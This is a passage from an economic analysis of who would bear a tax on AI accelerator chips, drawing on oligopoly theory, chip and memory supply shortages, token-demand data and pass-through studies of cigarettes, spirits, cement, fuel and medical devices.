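where h is the change in θ for a given proportional increase in output. If h is zero and demand is a straight line, the pass-through rate is 1/(1 + θ), so it rises from 50% under monopoly to 67% when θ is one half and 100% under perfect competition. This is the usual basis for saying that competition increases pass-through.

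The pattern does not hold for every demand curve. If demand has constant elasticity and sellers earn 75% margins, they pass on 400% of a specific tax whatever the value of θ. More competition at the same margin implies that market demand is less elastic, and the two effects cancel out.

The remaining term, h, tends to raise pass-through. In most standard models of companies that set prices for somewhat different products, such as Nvidia's and AMD's chips, competition weakens when all prices rise, because a larger share of the buyers who leave one seller buy nothing instead of switching to its rival.

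With several sellers, a tax can even increase profits. *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly* (Seade, 1983) derives simple tests for similar companies selling the same product at constant marginal cost. The tests use the elasticity of the slope of the demand curve, −QP″/P′. The price rises by more than a specific tax when this elasticity is above 1, and profits rise when it is above 2. A monopoly cannot have a stable price with a value above 2, so a tax always reduces its profits.

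Suppose two identical companies compete by choosing how many chips to make, both earn 75% margins, and demand has constant elasticity. The elasticity of market demand is then 2/3, and Seade's measure is 2.5. A tax of $8,000 per chip on both companies would raise the price from $40,000 to $72,000, cut sales by 32% and increase their combined profit by 22%. Profit rises because the tax leads both companies to cut output together, which they wanted to do but could not coordinate.

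Seade gives the example of the large oil companies, whose profits rose after the price of crude oil jumped in 1973, though he does not present this as a serious analysis of the industry. In *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly*, Anderson, de Palma and Kreider model companies that sell different products and compete on price. They found that in this case, too, both specific and ad valorem taxes can have pass-through rates above 100% and can raise short-run profits.

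Nvidia is unlikely to benefit in this way because, with about 86% of the accelerator market, it is much closer to a monopoly than to one of two equal competitors. The result also depends on demand staying inelastic after a very large price increase.

### Chips that escape the tax

A tax on every accelerator raises costs for both Nvidia and its rivals. If the tax doesn't cover some chips, buyers can avoid it by switching to those. The table compares the two cases for a tax of $8,000 per chip. It assumes two equally large sellers, each with a starting price of $40,000 and a marginal cost of $10,000. Demand is linear, and when either seller raises its price, half the sales it loses go to the other.

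| Outcome | Tax on both sellers | Tax on seller A only |
|---|---|---|
| A's buyers pay | $45,333 | $44,267 |
| B's buyers pay | $45,333 | $41,067 |
| Change in A's sales | −9% | −12% |
| Change in B's sales | −9% | +4% |
| Change in A's profit | −17% | −23% |
| Change in B's profit | −17% | +7% |

A passes on somewhat less of the narrower tax, 53% instead of 67%. The difference would be larger if B kept its price the same, but B raises its price when A does. B's customers therefore pay more too, and the government gets no revenue from that increase.

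Chips that hyperscalers design for themselves can limit Nvidia's price more sharply. Suppose a hyperscaler could do the same work with its own chip for $42,000, including design and the cost of adapting its software. If that chip escapes the tax, Nvidia cannot charge more than $42,000 including tax without losing the customer. Under an $8,000 specific tax, Nvidia would otherwise charge at least $44,000 with any of the three demand curves, so it would charge $42,000 in each case. It would keep $34,000 after tax, still far above its marginal cost, and the pass-through rate would be 25%.

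If the tax also covered the hyperscaler's own chip, the limit would rise to $50,000. Nvidia could then charge the price it prefers, which would be $44,000 if the demand curve was a straight line or $48,000 if it was exponential. A broad tax is therefore better for Nvidia and worse for its customers than a tax only on chips that companies sell.

Taxing in-house and purchased chips at the same rate could raise their users' costs by different amounts. A company that makes chips for its own use has no outside seller's margin to absorb part of the tax. A specific tax of $8,000 would raise its cost by the full $8,000, compared with $4,000 for a customer of a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve. If the in-house chip costs $10,000 to make, the tax would raise its cost by 80%. A 20% ad valorem tax would add $2,000 if the government valued the chip at its production cost, but about $8,000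 if it used the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

Since a specific tax is a larger share of the price of cheaper chips, it could also affect competition between Nvidia and rivals such as AMD. Weyl and Fabinger note that when an inferior product takes most of its customers from a better one, a tax on the inferior product can increase the industry's total profit because those customers return to the better product. A fixed tax on every accelerator could have some of this effect, although Nvidia would also pay it.

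Pass-through depends on how many buyers would switch to these alternatives if Nvidia's prices rose. Nvidia's market share is a poor measure of this because it reflects only what companies bought at current prices. More buyers would probably switch over several years than over a few months, because designing a chip and moving software to it take time.

### What is known about demand for AI computing

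There seems to be no good published estimate of the elasticity of demand for AI chips, and none at all of the demand curve's curvature. Researchers who need an elasticity for AI computing often assume one. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses values from 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing costs are small compared with the value of AI services. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes demand for running AI models has an elasticity above 1, on the grounds that lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

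The best data on how demand responds to price are for tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from many companies. They compared day-to-day price changes among companies offering the same model and found short-run elasticities just above 1. They could not fully rule out that demand was also affecting prices. Users can also switch to another company running the same model, so demand for tokens as a whole is probably less elastic.

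In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the list price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by about 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A temporary 50% discount for OpenRouter customers brought the total reductions to 90% and 60%. Average daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. These increases would imply demand elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9 if elasticity were constant and nothing else changed.

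But the models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, so use would probably have grown anyway. Average use was 38% higher in the six days after the discount ended than during it.

OpenRouter also reports that about three-quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from OpenAI's competitors. This cannot show how much of the new use came from users switching, because one company's share can rise only if another's falls. Most competitors' token counts rose during the discount, although they might have risen faster without it.

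Long-run trends are even harder to interpret. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that weekly use on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Prices for a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year. If lower prices caused all of this growth, the elasticity of demand would be about 3. But models also became much more capable, and OpenRouter attracted new customers.

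Zhang and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers the most price-sensitive part of the market. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and AI developers' own consumer products. Prices also rarely change once a model is on sale. Developers adjusted the price of a given closed model in fewer than 5% of months, so there is little variation from which to estimate an elasticity, let alone how it changes as the price rises.

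Even a reliable elasticity for tokens would not apply directly to chips. Suppose chips account for half the cost of a token and AI companies pass on their costs in full. A 10% rise in chip prices would then raise token prices by 5%. If the elasticity for tokens is 1, token use would fall by 5%, which implies an elasticity of 0.5 for chips. Buyers could reduce their purchases further by keeping old chips longer or using them more efficiently. Token data also don't measure demand for chips used to train models.

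The only evidence on the curvature of demand comes from other products. Burya and Mishra (2022) used retail sales data and found that demand usually becomes more elastic as prices rise, and that companies with larger market shares pass on less of a cost increase. If the first finding holds for AI chips, the pass-through rate of a specific tax would be below the 400% that constant elasticity implies. It could still be 100% or somewhat more, because exponential demand, which implies 100%, also becomes more elastic as prices rise.

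The largest buyers could turn to in-house chips if Nvidia's prices rose far enough, which is another reason to doubt the 400% figure. A case between the straight-line and exponential ones seems most plausible, which would put pass-through at 15% to 29% for a 20% ad valorem tax and 50% to 100% for an $8,000 specific tax. This is a guess based on evidence about groceries and a few facts about the chip market. Pass-through would be higher if a group of buyers were willing to pay almost anything for chips.

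The low elasticities for AI computing are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's margin. A monopolist with a 75% margin should face an elasticity of 4/3. If the elasticity were below 1, the company could raise its price and collect more revenue while making fewer chips. Competition could explain the gap, because buyers can switch from Nvidia to other suppliers without giving up AI computing. Demand may also be more elastic over several years than in the short-run data.

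Nvidia may instead be charging less than the price that would maximize its current profit, perhaps to keep customers from developing their own chips. In that case the formulas above do not apply, because they assume that Nvidia already charges its most profitable price. Nvidia could raise prices even without a tax, and it might use a tax as an occasion to do so.

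## What changes when factories cannot make enough chips?

A tax gives a monopolist a reason to sell fewer chips, which raises the price. If a parts shortage already holds sales below the number the monopolist would choose, a moderate tax doesn't reduce them further, so the price stays the same and the seller bears the tax. Nvidia says it is short of parts. But if it has been charging less than buyers would pay during the shortage, it could pass the whole tax on to them.

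### How short supply is

Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, roughly calendar 2027 (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026). In August, when the forecast was 70%, finance chief Colette Kress said customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling. Martin, in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026), put unmet demand at more than $100 billion and reported waits of up to a year for some systems. Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028 (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*, 2026).

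Customers who expect rationing may ask for more chips than they need, which would exaggerate the shortage. TSMC said on its October earnings call that it allows for this by looking at customers' finances, data center construction and power supply, and that it still finds more demand than it can meet. According to a Korean account of the call, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, the company expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Chen (2026) reported in September, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that the shortage covers both TSMC's most advanced processors and its CoWoS packaging.

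Memory is the constraint Nvidia complains about most. SK Hynix has requests for more than twice as much HBM as it can ship, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). Fourteen customers have signed long-term agreements covering more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, but the claim that output is sold out through 2029 also includes deals still under negotiation. SK Hynix benefits when buyers expect a long shortage, but Nvidia's decision to lower the memory speed its Rubin chips require by 13%, which lets more of the available memory qualify, suggests the shortage is real.

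By August, Nvidia had also committed $160 billion to memory suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). In November, its total commitments were $390 billion, or $540 billion including those to customers (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Some of this money pays for suppliers to expand, and in return Nvidia reserves the new capacity (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*).

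The table shows when some of the new supply should arrive. The TSMC dates are from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's October call. The substrate dates are from Nvidia's November announcement of its supplier agreements, and SK Hynix's forecast is from Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

| Input | Expected relief |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometer processors | TSMC's second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027; an additional factory in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2028 |
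| Substrates, the small boards beneath chip packages | Production from Kinsus's expansion starts in the second half of 2027, with the full increase due in the third quarter of 2028 |
| Memory | SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 |

SK Hynix's chief executive said in July that 2027 would be the worst year for the memory shortage (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

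Capacity is still growing. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of roughly 40%. It is therefore reasonable to treat output as fixed over a few months, but not over several years.

### When the price already matches demand to supply

Suppose demand for chips falls in a straight line as the price rises, reaching zero at $60,000. Each chip costs $10,000 to make, and the factories can make 100. Buyers want exactly 100 chips at $40,000, so that is the clearing price. A monopolist with unlimited capacity would make 125 chips and charge $35,000 each, but the factories limit it to 100.

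The last chip sells for $40,000 but adds only about $20,000 to the seller's revenue, because selling it means accepting a slightly lower price on all the others. Since the chip costs $10,000 to make, selling it is still worthwhile under any fixed tax below $10,000 per chip. The seller therefore still makes 100 chips and sells them at the same price. The tax comes out of scarcity rent, the extra income that exists only because output can't expand to meet demand.

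An ad valorem tax affects the price only by raising the effective cost of a chip, which doesn't reach $20,000 until the rate is 100%. Any lower rate leaves the buyer's price unchanged. At 20%, the government collects $6,667 per chip and the seller's profit falls from $30,000 to $23,333.

Larger taxes do raise the price. With a specific tax of $14,000, the seller would cut output to 90 chips and charge $42,000. The seller would absorb the first $10,000 of the tax and pass on half of the remaining $4,000 to the buyer.

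The size of the tax that a seller will absorb depends on the elasticity of demand, e, at the clearing price P. If each chip costs c to make, the limit for a specific tax is

P(1 − 1/e) − c

In the example, e is 2, so the limit for a specific tax is $10,000. If e were 1.5, the limit would be $3,333 for a specific tax, or a rate of 33% for an ad valorem tax. An $8,000 specific tax would then raise the price, but a 20% ad valorem tax would not. If e were 4/3, the limit would be zero, because the seller would choose to make 100 chips even if it could make more.

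Nvidia's payments to suppliers are therefore useful evidence, because a company satisfied with its current output would have little reason to finance more capacity unless it was preparing only for future demand. Fuel taxes imposed when refineries are running at full capacity test the theory more directly.

The result also assumes that the tax covers every chip. If only one country taxes chips, Nvidia can sell more of them elsewhere, even if its total output is fixed. Suppose the taxing country usually buys 70 of the 100 chips, demand abroad responds to price in the same way, and Nvidia must receive the same amount per chip after tax wherever it sells. An $8,000 tax would then raise the price at home to $42,400 and lower it abroad to $34,400. Buyers at home would bear 30% of the tax, and about eight chips would move abroad. Limits on sales to China reduce Nvidia's ability to redirect chips.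 Its forecast for the October 2026 quarter included no sales of data center computing products there, according to EconoTimes.

The number of chips is also not strictly fixed, because the shortage is of wafers, packaging and memory. Nvidia can make more chips from the same supply of memory by putting less in each. A tax of a fixed amount per chip would instead encourage it to make fewer chips with more memory. The chip count and the tax revenue could then fall by more than computing power.

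### When Nvidia rations chips

Nvidia may be charging less than the clearing price and deciding which customers get chips. In the same example, suppose it charges $30,000. Buyers want 150 chips at that price, but the factories still make only 100.

A 20% tax adds $6,000 per chip, which raises the price to $36,000 if Nvidia passes it all on. At that price, buyers want 120 chips, which is still more than Nvidia can make, so it can charge the full $36,000 without losing a sale. Pass-through is 100%, and Nvidia's profit stays at $20,000 per chip.

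Before the tax, a buyer that received an allocation paid $30,000 for a chip it could have resold for about $40,000. The tax takes $6,000 of that $10,000 gain. The market rent for computing time need not change, because it depends on how many chips are running and how much users want them, and the tax affects neither. A cloud company would pay more for its chips and make less profit from renting them out.

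In this example, Nvidia could pass a tax of up to 33% on to buyers in full. With a 50% tax, it could charge no more than $40,000 per chip, including the tax, without leaving chips unsold. It would keep $26,667 of that and pass on 75% of the tax.

But Nvidia could charge $40,000 even without a tax, so its response to one depends on why it keeps the price lower. If it wants to discourage customers from designing their own chips, it may absorb some of the tax to keep their total bill down, especially if in-house chips are exempt. If it wants to avoid accusations of exploiting the shortage, it may pass on the full tax, since customers can see that the money goes to the government. It would also try to pass on the tax if it sets prices to reach a target margin.

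### Which case fits the evidence

Long waits and unmet orders suggest that Nvidia is charging less than the clearing price, at which every buyer willing to pay could get a chip. Martin also found that system prices were rising fast before Nvidia had raised its own prices by as much as its partners feared. One seller of Nvidia systems said Supermicro could deliver certain models in about two weeks because it had bought stock in advance, while other manufacturers quoted 12 to 16 weeks. Chips available immediately seem to be worth more than their list price.

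Rising rents on old chips are further evidence of this. Kress said in May that since the start of 2026, rents had risen 20% for the H100, launched in 2022, and 15% for the A100, launched in 2020 (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. If buyers expect higher rents to last, they should also be willing to pay more for new chips.

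Rising rents don't settle the matter, though, because the clearing price could be rising just as fast. The figures also came from the company selling the chips and cover only the first months of the year. Resale prices would be a better test. If new GPUs regularly resold for well above what Nvidia charged, its price would have to be below the clearing price, but there seems to be no good public record of such sales.

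Nvidia's gross margin rose only slightly, from 73.4% in the October quarter of 2025 to 74.8% a year later, while revenue doubled and the shortage persisted. It might have risen more if Nvidia had been charging as much as buyers would pay, although higher memory costs could have offset price increases. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80% in its September quarter, compared with Nvidia's 67% in the October quarter, which suggests that memory makers have been less restrained in their pricing.

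Nvidia has been using its own money to help AI labs and other customers buy its systems. This fits less well with rationing, because such support seems unnecessary for a company with more orders than chips. Nvidia may be trying to influence which customers grow, or to keep them from moving to rival chips. The support also works as a discount, so list prices could overstate what those customers pay.

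Kress's forecasts give a rough idea of how much tax Nvidia could add to its prices. If customers want twice the current year's supply and Nvidia can provide 1.70 to 1.75 times that supply, demand exceeds supply by 14% to 18%. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, the price would have to rise by 31% to 38% to bring demand down to supply, so Nvidia could add a 20% tax in full. At an elasticity of 4/3, a rise of 11% to 13% would be enough, and adding the full tax would leave chips unsold. The elasticity above which the full tax would leave chips unsold is between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how much Nvidia can supply. This calculation takes customers' forecasts at face value and uses revenue as a stand-in for the number of chips.

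I suspect both cases exist in the same market, but outsiders can't observe enough about individual deals to confirm it. A large customer with a reserved allocation probably pays less than the clearing price, so most of a modest tax would be added to its bill. A smaller company buying scarce stock from a reseller may already be paying close to the clearing price. In that case, the reseller could not recover from the customer the tax it had paid to Nvidia.

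### Sharing the tax with suppliers

Nvidia has collected the scarcity rent so far. If memory is the scarcest part, memory makers can take much of that rent by raising their prices, and a tax on chips could then reduce their earnings.

Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips and the other parts cost $5,000 per chip. With the demand curve from the earlier example, the 100th chip adds $20,000 to Nvidia's revenue. The memory makers can therefore charge up to $15,000 per chip and still sell all their memory. Bernstein's memory price forecast for 2027 implies a similar figure, $15,300 per Rubin GPU.

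| Per chip | No tax | 20% ad valorem | $8,000 specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Government receives | none | $6,667 | $8,000 |
| Memory makers receive | $15,000 | $11,667 | $7,000 |
| Other suppliers receive | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Nvidia keeps | $20,000 | $16,667 | $20,000 |

The $8,000 specific tax reduces what Nvidia will pay for the last chip's memory by $8,000. The memory makers still have the same amount to sell, so the price of the memory in every chip falls by $8,000 and they bear the whole tax. The ad valorem tax takes only $3,333 of the $20,000 in added revenue from the last chip, so the price of each chip's memory falls by $3,333. The memory makers bear half of this tax and Nvidia bears the other half.

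Real suppliers would probably give up less. Their factories can also make ordinary memory for phones and computers, which is scarce too and exempt from a tax on AI chips. If ordinary memory were worth the equivalent of $10,000 per AI chip to memory makers, they would not accept $7,000 from Nvidia. Under the $8,000 tax, they would shift some production to ordinary memory, AI chip output would fall to about 92, and buyers would pay $41,500. Memory makers would bear $5,000 of the tax per chip, and Nvidia and its customers would each bear $1,500.

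Memory prices are also negotiated. Being the largest HBM customer helps Nvidia less when it has already promised to buy large quantities and needs more, because it can hardly threaten to refuse a deal.

TSMC is in an even stronger position. Industry sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) say the company has become more open about its bargaining power. TSMC can sell processor capacity to Apple and others whose chips the tax might not cover. Packaging capacity has fewer other uses, and Nvidia is paying for more of it at Amkor and SPIL, which may eventually give Nvidia some leverage. But TSMC receives so little of a B200's price that even a 10% discount from TSMC would cover less than 3% of an $8,000 tax.

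Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies, each adding its own markup, produces less and charges more than one combined company would. But when factory capacity already limits how many chips are made, the markups mainly determine how the companies divide the rent. They raise the buyer's price only if they become so large that Nvidia wants fewer chips than the factories can supply.

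Long-term contracts delay any sharing of the tax. *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reports that memory makers had finished much of their bargaining over 2027 capacity by August 2026. If a tax began in 2027, Nvidia would already have committed to much of that year's supply. Because it would have to pay for those parts whether or not it used them, it would have even less reason to cut output and would bear more of the tax at first.

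How long this lasts depends on whether the contracts fix prices as well as quantities. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected, despite its close relationships with all three suppliers, which suggests that at least some prices can still move. If contracts let memory prices follow the market, suppliers could begin to share a tax before the contracts expire. Some of Nvidia's arrangements last much longer than a year. Its payments for new packaging lines at SPIL run through mid-2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Locks In Supply Chain Capacity for AI Buildout Through Mid-2029* (2026).

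### As capacity grows

Buyers lose the protection of a shortage as factories expand. The table shows what buyers would pay at different levels of capacity in the earlier example, where Nvidia charges the clearing price and a chip costs $10,000 to make.

| Capacity | No tax | 20% ad valorem | $8,000 specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 110 chips | $38,000 | $38,000 | $39,000 |
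| 125 chips or more | $35,000 | $36,000 | $39,000 |

At a capacity of 125 chips, pass-through is 17% for the ad valorem tax and 50% for the specific tax. Buyers might not notice, because under the specific tax the price still falls from $40,000 to $39,000 as factories expand. Without the tax, it would have fallen to $35,000. Comparing prices before and after the tax would miss this $4,000 difference, and the untaxed price would be hard to estimate because demand for AI chips is growing so fast.

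The tax could also slow the expansion of chip-making capacity. In the example, the capacity to make one more chip is worth $10,000 to Nvidia before the tax. A 20% ad valorem tax cuts that to $6,667, and an $8,000 specific tax cuts it to $2,000. Suppose new capacity costs $5,000 per chip, spread over its working life. Without a tax, expansion would be profitable until the price fell to $37,500. With the ad valorem tax, expansion would stop at a price of $39,000, and with the specific tax there would be no expansion at all. Measured against the $37,500 price without a tax, pass-through would be 23% for the ad valorem tax and 31% for the specific tax.

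A tax that began in 2027 would probably have little effect on chip supply before 2029. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona factory and is installing the equipment, so the tax would be unlikely to stop it from opening. Kinsus's expansion will take almost two years from Nvidia's announcement to full capacity.

Nvidia would also still have money to finance suppliers. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone, according to its results. Expansion would depend on whether each new production line still earned enough after the tax. At current margins, most lines probably would under a modest ad valorem tax, while a large specific tax is more likely to stop some of them.

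Today's investment in memory could also lead to overcapacity, a risk Howell (2026) discusses in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Memory makers would then earn little scarcity rent that could absorb a tax, and Nvidia would pass the tax on like any monopolist that can expand output.

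## What happened to prices when other concentrated industries were taxed?

In most of the concentrated industries economists have studied, prices rose by about the amount of the tax, and in some they rose by considerably more. But nearly all of those industries could have increased production, most of the taxes were a fixed amount per unit, and few of the sellers had margins close to Nvidia's. There is less evidence on factories running at full capacity and on high-margin products, and it either suggests that sellers pass on less of the tax or is inconclusive.

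### Cigarettes, soft drinks and spirits

A few companies make most of the cigarettes sold in the United States, and states tax cigarettes by the pack. Older studies often found that prices rose by more than the tax, but recent studies found that they rose by less. *Ethnic Diversity and Cigarette Tax Shifting*, a study of supermarket sales, attributes the smaller increase to smokers searching for lower prices.

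Harding, Leibtag and Lovenheim (2012), in *The Heterogeneous Geographic and Socioeconomic Incidence of Cigarette Taxes*, used the Nielsen Homescan panel, which records what households buy and where they live. They found an average pass-through rate of about 86%, with lower rates where smokers could more easily reach a state with lower taxes. Chiou and Muehlegger also found lower pass-through near low-tax borders, especially for cartons, which smokers most often buy across the border. Pass-through was higher for discount cigarettes, whose buyers are less sensitive to price.

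Philadelphia stores passed on 97% of a tax on sweetened drinks, raising prices by 34%, even though customers could easily shop elsewhere. Seiler, Tuchman and Yao (2020) found this in *The Impact of Soda Taxes* by comparing several thousand taxed and untaxed drinks at a large set of stores in and around the city. The tax must therefore have been about 35% of the original price, which makes this one of the few studies of a tax larger than the 20% used in the examples for AI chips.

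Sales in Philadelphia fell by 46%. Seiler and colleagues found that more than half of the lost sales moved to stores outside the city, so total sales fell by only 22%. Dividing these declines by the price increase gives an elasticity of about 1.4 for the city but only 0.6 for the whole area. If only one country taxed AI chips, its own purchases could likewise fall by a larger percentage than worldwide computing power.

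Grocery stores could hardly have absorbed a tax equal to a third of the price, because their margins are too thin. They can also usually order more drinks without paying a higher wholesale price, so they are close to the competitive case with unlimited supply. Nvidia, by contrast, could absorb a 35% tax and still make a profit on every chip.

Studies of spirits have found the highest pass-through rates. In *Discrete Prices and the Incidence and Efficiency of Excise Taxes*, Conlon and Rao (2019) used scanner data to compare prices before and three months after tax increases of $1.07 a liter in Illinois (884 stores), 24 cents in Connecticut (34 stores) and 14 cents in Louisiana (310 stores). In five of the seven combinations of state and bottle size, pass-through was clearly above 100% and closer to 200%. When they fitted a straight line to all the data, the rate was 176% for a very small tax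 and 125% for a tax of $1 a bottle.

Conlon and Rao trace this to how stores set prices. In Connecticut, 91% of prices ended in 99 cents, and most price changes were a whole number of dollars. Almost 60% of prices there did not change in the quarter when the tax rose. If a 25-cent tax leads stores to raise 40% of their prices by $1 and leave the rest unchanged, the average price rises by 40 cents, a pass-through rate of 160%, even without an unusual demand curve.

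Small differences in a tax can then matter a lot. In one of their simulations, raising the tax by 52 cents a liter instead of 37.5 cents pushes the prices of many more bottles up to the next dollar. For each dollar of tax revenue, the value of the purchases that buyers give up is ten times as large.

Earlier research on alcohol also found over-shifting. Conlon and Rao cite a median pass-through rate of about 120% for leading brands of spirits after state tax changes between 1960 and 1975, and rates of 147% to 210% for spirits after Alaska more than doubled its alcohol taxes in 2002. *The Pass-Through of Alcohol Excise Taxes to Prices in OECD Countries* covers 27 countries from 2003 to 2016. Its estimates run from 85% for gin to 240% for wine, but they are imprecise, with a range of 34% to 135% for gin.

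These findings provide little evidence about AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. Large buyers negotiate the price, and rounding it to the nearest dollar, or even the nearest $100, would barely affect the pass-through of an $8,000 tax.

### Cement and other manufactured goods

Cement, like AI chips, is sold by few companies at apparently high margins. It is expensive to transport, so a handful of plants serve each region. Kilns burn a lot of fuel, and an increase in fuel prices affects a plant much like a specific tax, because it adds a set dollar amount to the cost of each ton.

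*Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* (Miller, Osborne and Sheu, 2014) studied nearly 40 years of cement prices and found that producers passed on industry-wide cost increases in full, however much competition they faced. When only one company's costs rose, it passed on just part of the increase, and less where competition was stronger. The published version of the paper found that prices rose by somewhat more than fuel costs did.

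RBB Economics, in a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, also distinguishes a cost that affects one company from a cost that affects its whole industry. An excise on every AI accelerator would affect the whole industry. If the excise exempted in-house chips, it would affect only part of the industry, and the cement results suggest that Nvidia and AMD would pass on less of it.

Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, used census data on individual plants from 1972 to 1997 to study cement and five other industries. They first estimated how each plant's output depended on its labor, materials and equipment to infer how far its price exceeded its marginal cost. Then they isolated the changes in marginal cost caused by changes in national fuel prices. When coal becomes more expensive, for example, electricity costs rise most in states that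 generate much of their electricity from coal.

On average, a $1 increase in marginal cost raised prices by about 70 cents. The table gives the results by industry, with the customers' share of the combined loss to customers and producers in the last column.

| Industry | Margin over marginal cost | Pass-through rate | Customers' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 57% | 181% | 46% |
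| Boxes | 32% | 144% | 63% |
| Plywood | 32% | 107% | 64% |
| Bread | 17% | 68% | 43% |
| Concrete | 11% | 78% | 58% |
| Gasoline refining | 10% | 32% | 31% |

Ganapati and colleagues advise caution about the results for bread and gasoline, because fuel prices did not predict those plants' costs well. In all six industries, producers bore a substantial part of the loss. Cement producers bore more than half of it even though their prices rose by much more than their costs did, just as a monopolist can lose from a tax even when it raises its price by more than the tax.

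In the table, pass-through seems to rise with margins, which would put Nvidia's rate very high, but part of this pattern comes from how the rate is calculated. A 1% rise in the marginal cost of cement raised its price by about 0.78%. Cement sold for an estimated 2.3 times its marginal cost, so the researchers multiplied 0.78 by 2.3 to get a pass-through rate of roughly 180%. If cement sold for 1.5 times its marginal cost instead, the same price response would mean a rate of about 116%.

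The estimated margin is also open to doubt. The margin multiplied by the elasticity of demand should be at most 1, Weyl and Fabinger's value for a monopoly. For cement, the study's margin of 57% and elasticity of 2.90 give 1.65. That would mean cement companies charge more than a monopolist would choose to, so at least one of the two estimates is probably too high.

The studies also disagree about how much of the cost producers bear. The published version of the Miller paper estimates that cement producers would bear about 11% of the cost of carbon regulation, compared with 54% of an energy cost increase in the Ganapati study. Both find that prices rise by more than costs do. The estimates probably differ because the studies attribute different amounts of market power to producers, since the Miller paper takes its estimates of competition from other research.

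Margins in the industry also changed over time. Miller, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Market Power*, found that concentration and markups in US cement rose between 1974 and 2019 but prices did not. They attribute this to a new type of kiln. A single margin for 1972 to 1997 therefore averages over years when the industry was changing.

### Producers running near full capacity

Fuel taxes are the closest test of the prediction that sellers bear a tax when they cannot expand output. Refineries take years to build, and existing ones sometimes run near full capacity.

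Research on gasoline and diesel usually finds full pass-through. But Conlon and Rao report that Marion and Muehlegger (2011) found prices may not adjust fully when supply is inelastic or inventories are high. The finding on inelastic supply supports the prediction for a market in which price balances supply and demand. The finding on inventories is also relevant because Nvidia has committed to buy parts, which puts it in a similar position to a refiner with full tanks that has already paid for the fuel and needs to sell it.

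Fuel differs from AI chips in two important ways. Fuel prices change daily, and drivers can nearly always buy as much as they want at the posted price, so the research does not apply to the case in which Nvidia rations chips. Refining supply also tends to stay tight for only weeks or months, while Nvidia expects its shortage to last much longer.

The 32% pass-through rate for gasoline refining in the Ganapati study probably isn't further support. The estimate relies on differences in electricity costs between states. A refinery whose local electricity becomes more expensive still has to compete with refineries elsewhere, so it would have trouble raising its price even with plenty of spare capacity.

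Electricity generators have many fixed plants but can still pass on a cost in full. Power plants in the European Union must hold permits for the carbon they emit. Fabra and Reguant (2014) studied how the cost of these permits affected wholesale electricity prices in Spain, and Ganapati and colleagues list that study among those that found a pass-through rate of 100%.

In a wholesale power market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand generally sets the price for everyone. If that plant burns gas or coal, it adds the cost of its permits to its bid, which raises the price. This happens even when nuclear and hydroelectric plants are running at full capacity, because the plant that sets the price can still produce more. When AI chip factories are full, no other producer can supply the next chip at a higher price.

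### A percentage tax on medical devices

From 2013 to 2015, the United States taxed medical devices at 2.3% of the manufacturer's price. Manufacturers and importers paid the tax, so it resembles the ad valorem version of a chip excise. Makers of pacemakers and other advanced devices also probably have margins closer to Nvidia's than fuel or grocery sellers do. But researchers disagree about who bore the tax, and they rely on theory and company accounts, not device prices.

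The Congressional Research Service's *The Medical Device Excise Tax* (2015) concluded that buyers would probably bear most of the tax. Makers of basic products such as needles face many competitors and have little profit to give up. For advanced devices, the report argued that sellers with market power could also pass on the full tax.

The report put the elasticity of demand for devices between 0.008 and 0.2. The lower figure comes from multiplying an elasticity of 0.2 for health care by the 4% of health spending that goes to devices. This calculation assumes that hospitals cannot use fewer devices per treatment. Chips account for much more than 4% of the cost of AI computing, so the same method would give a much higher elasticity for them.

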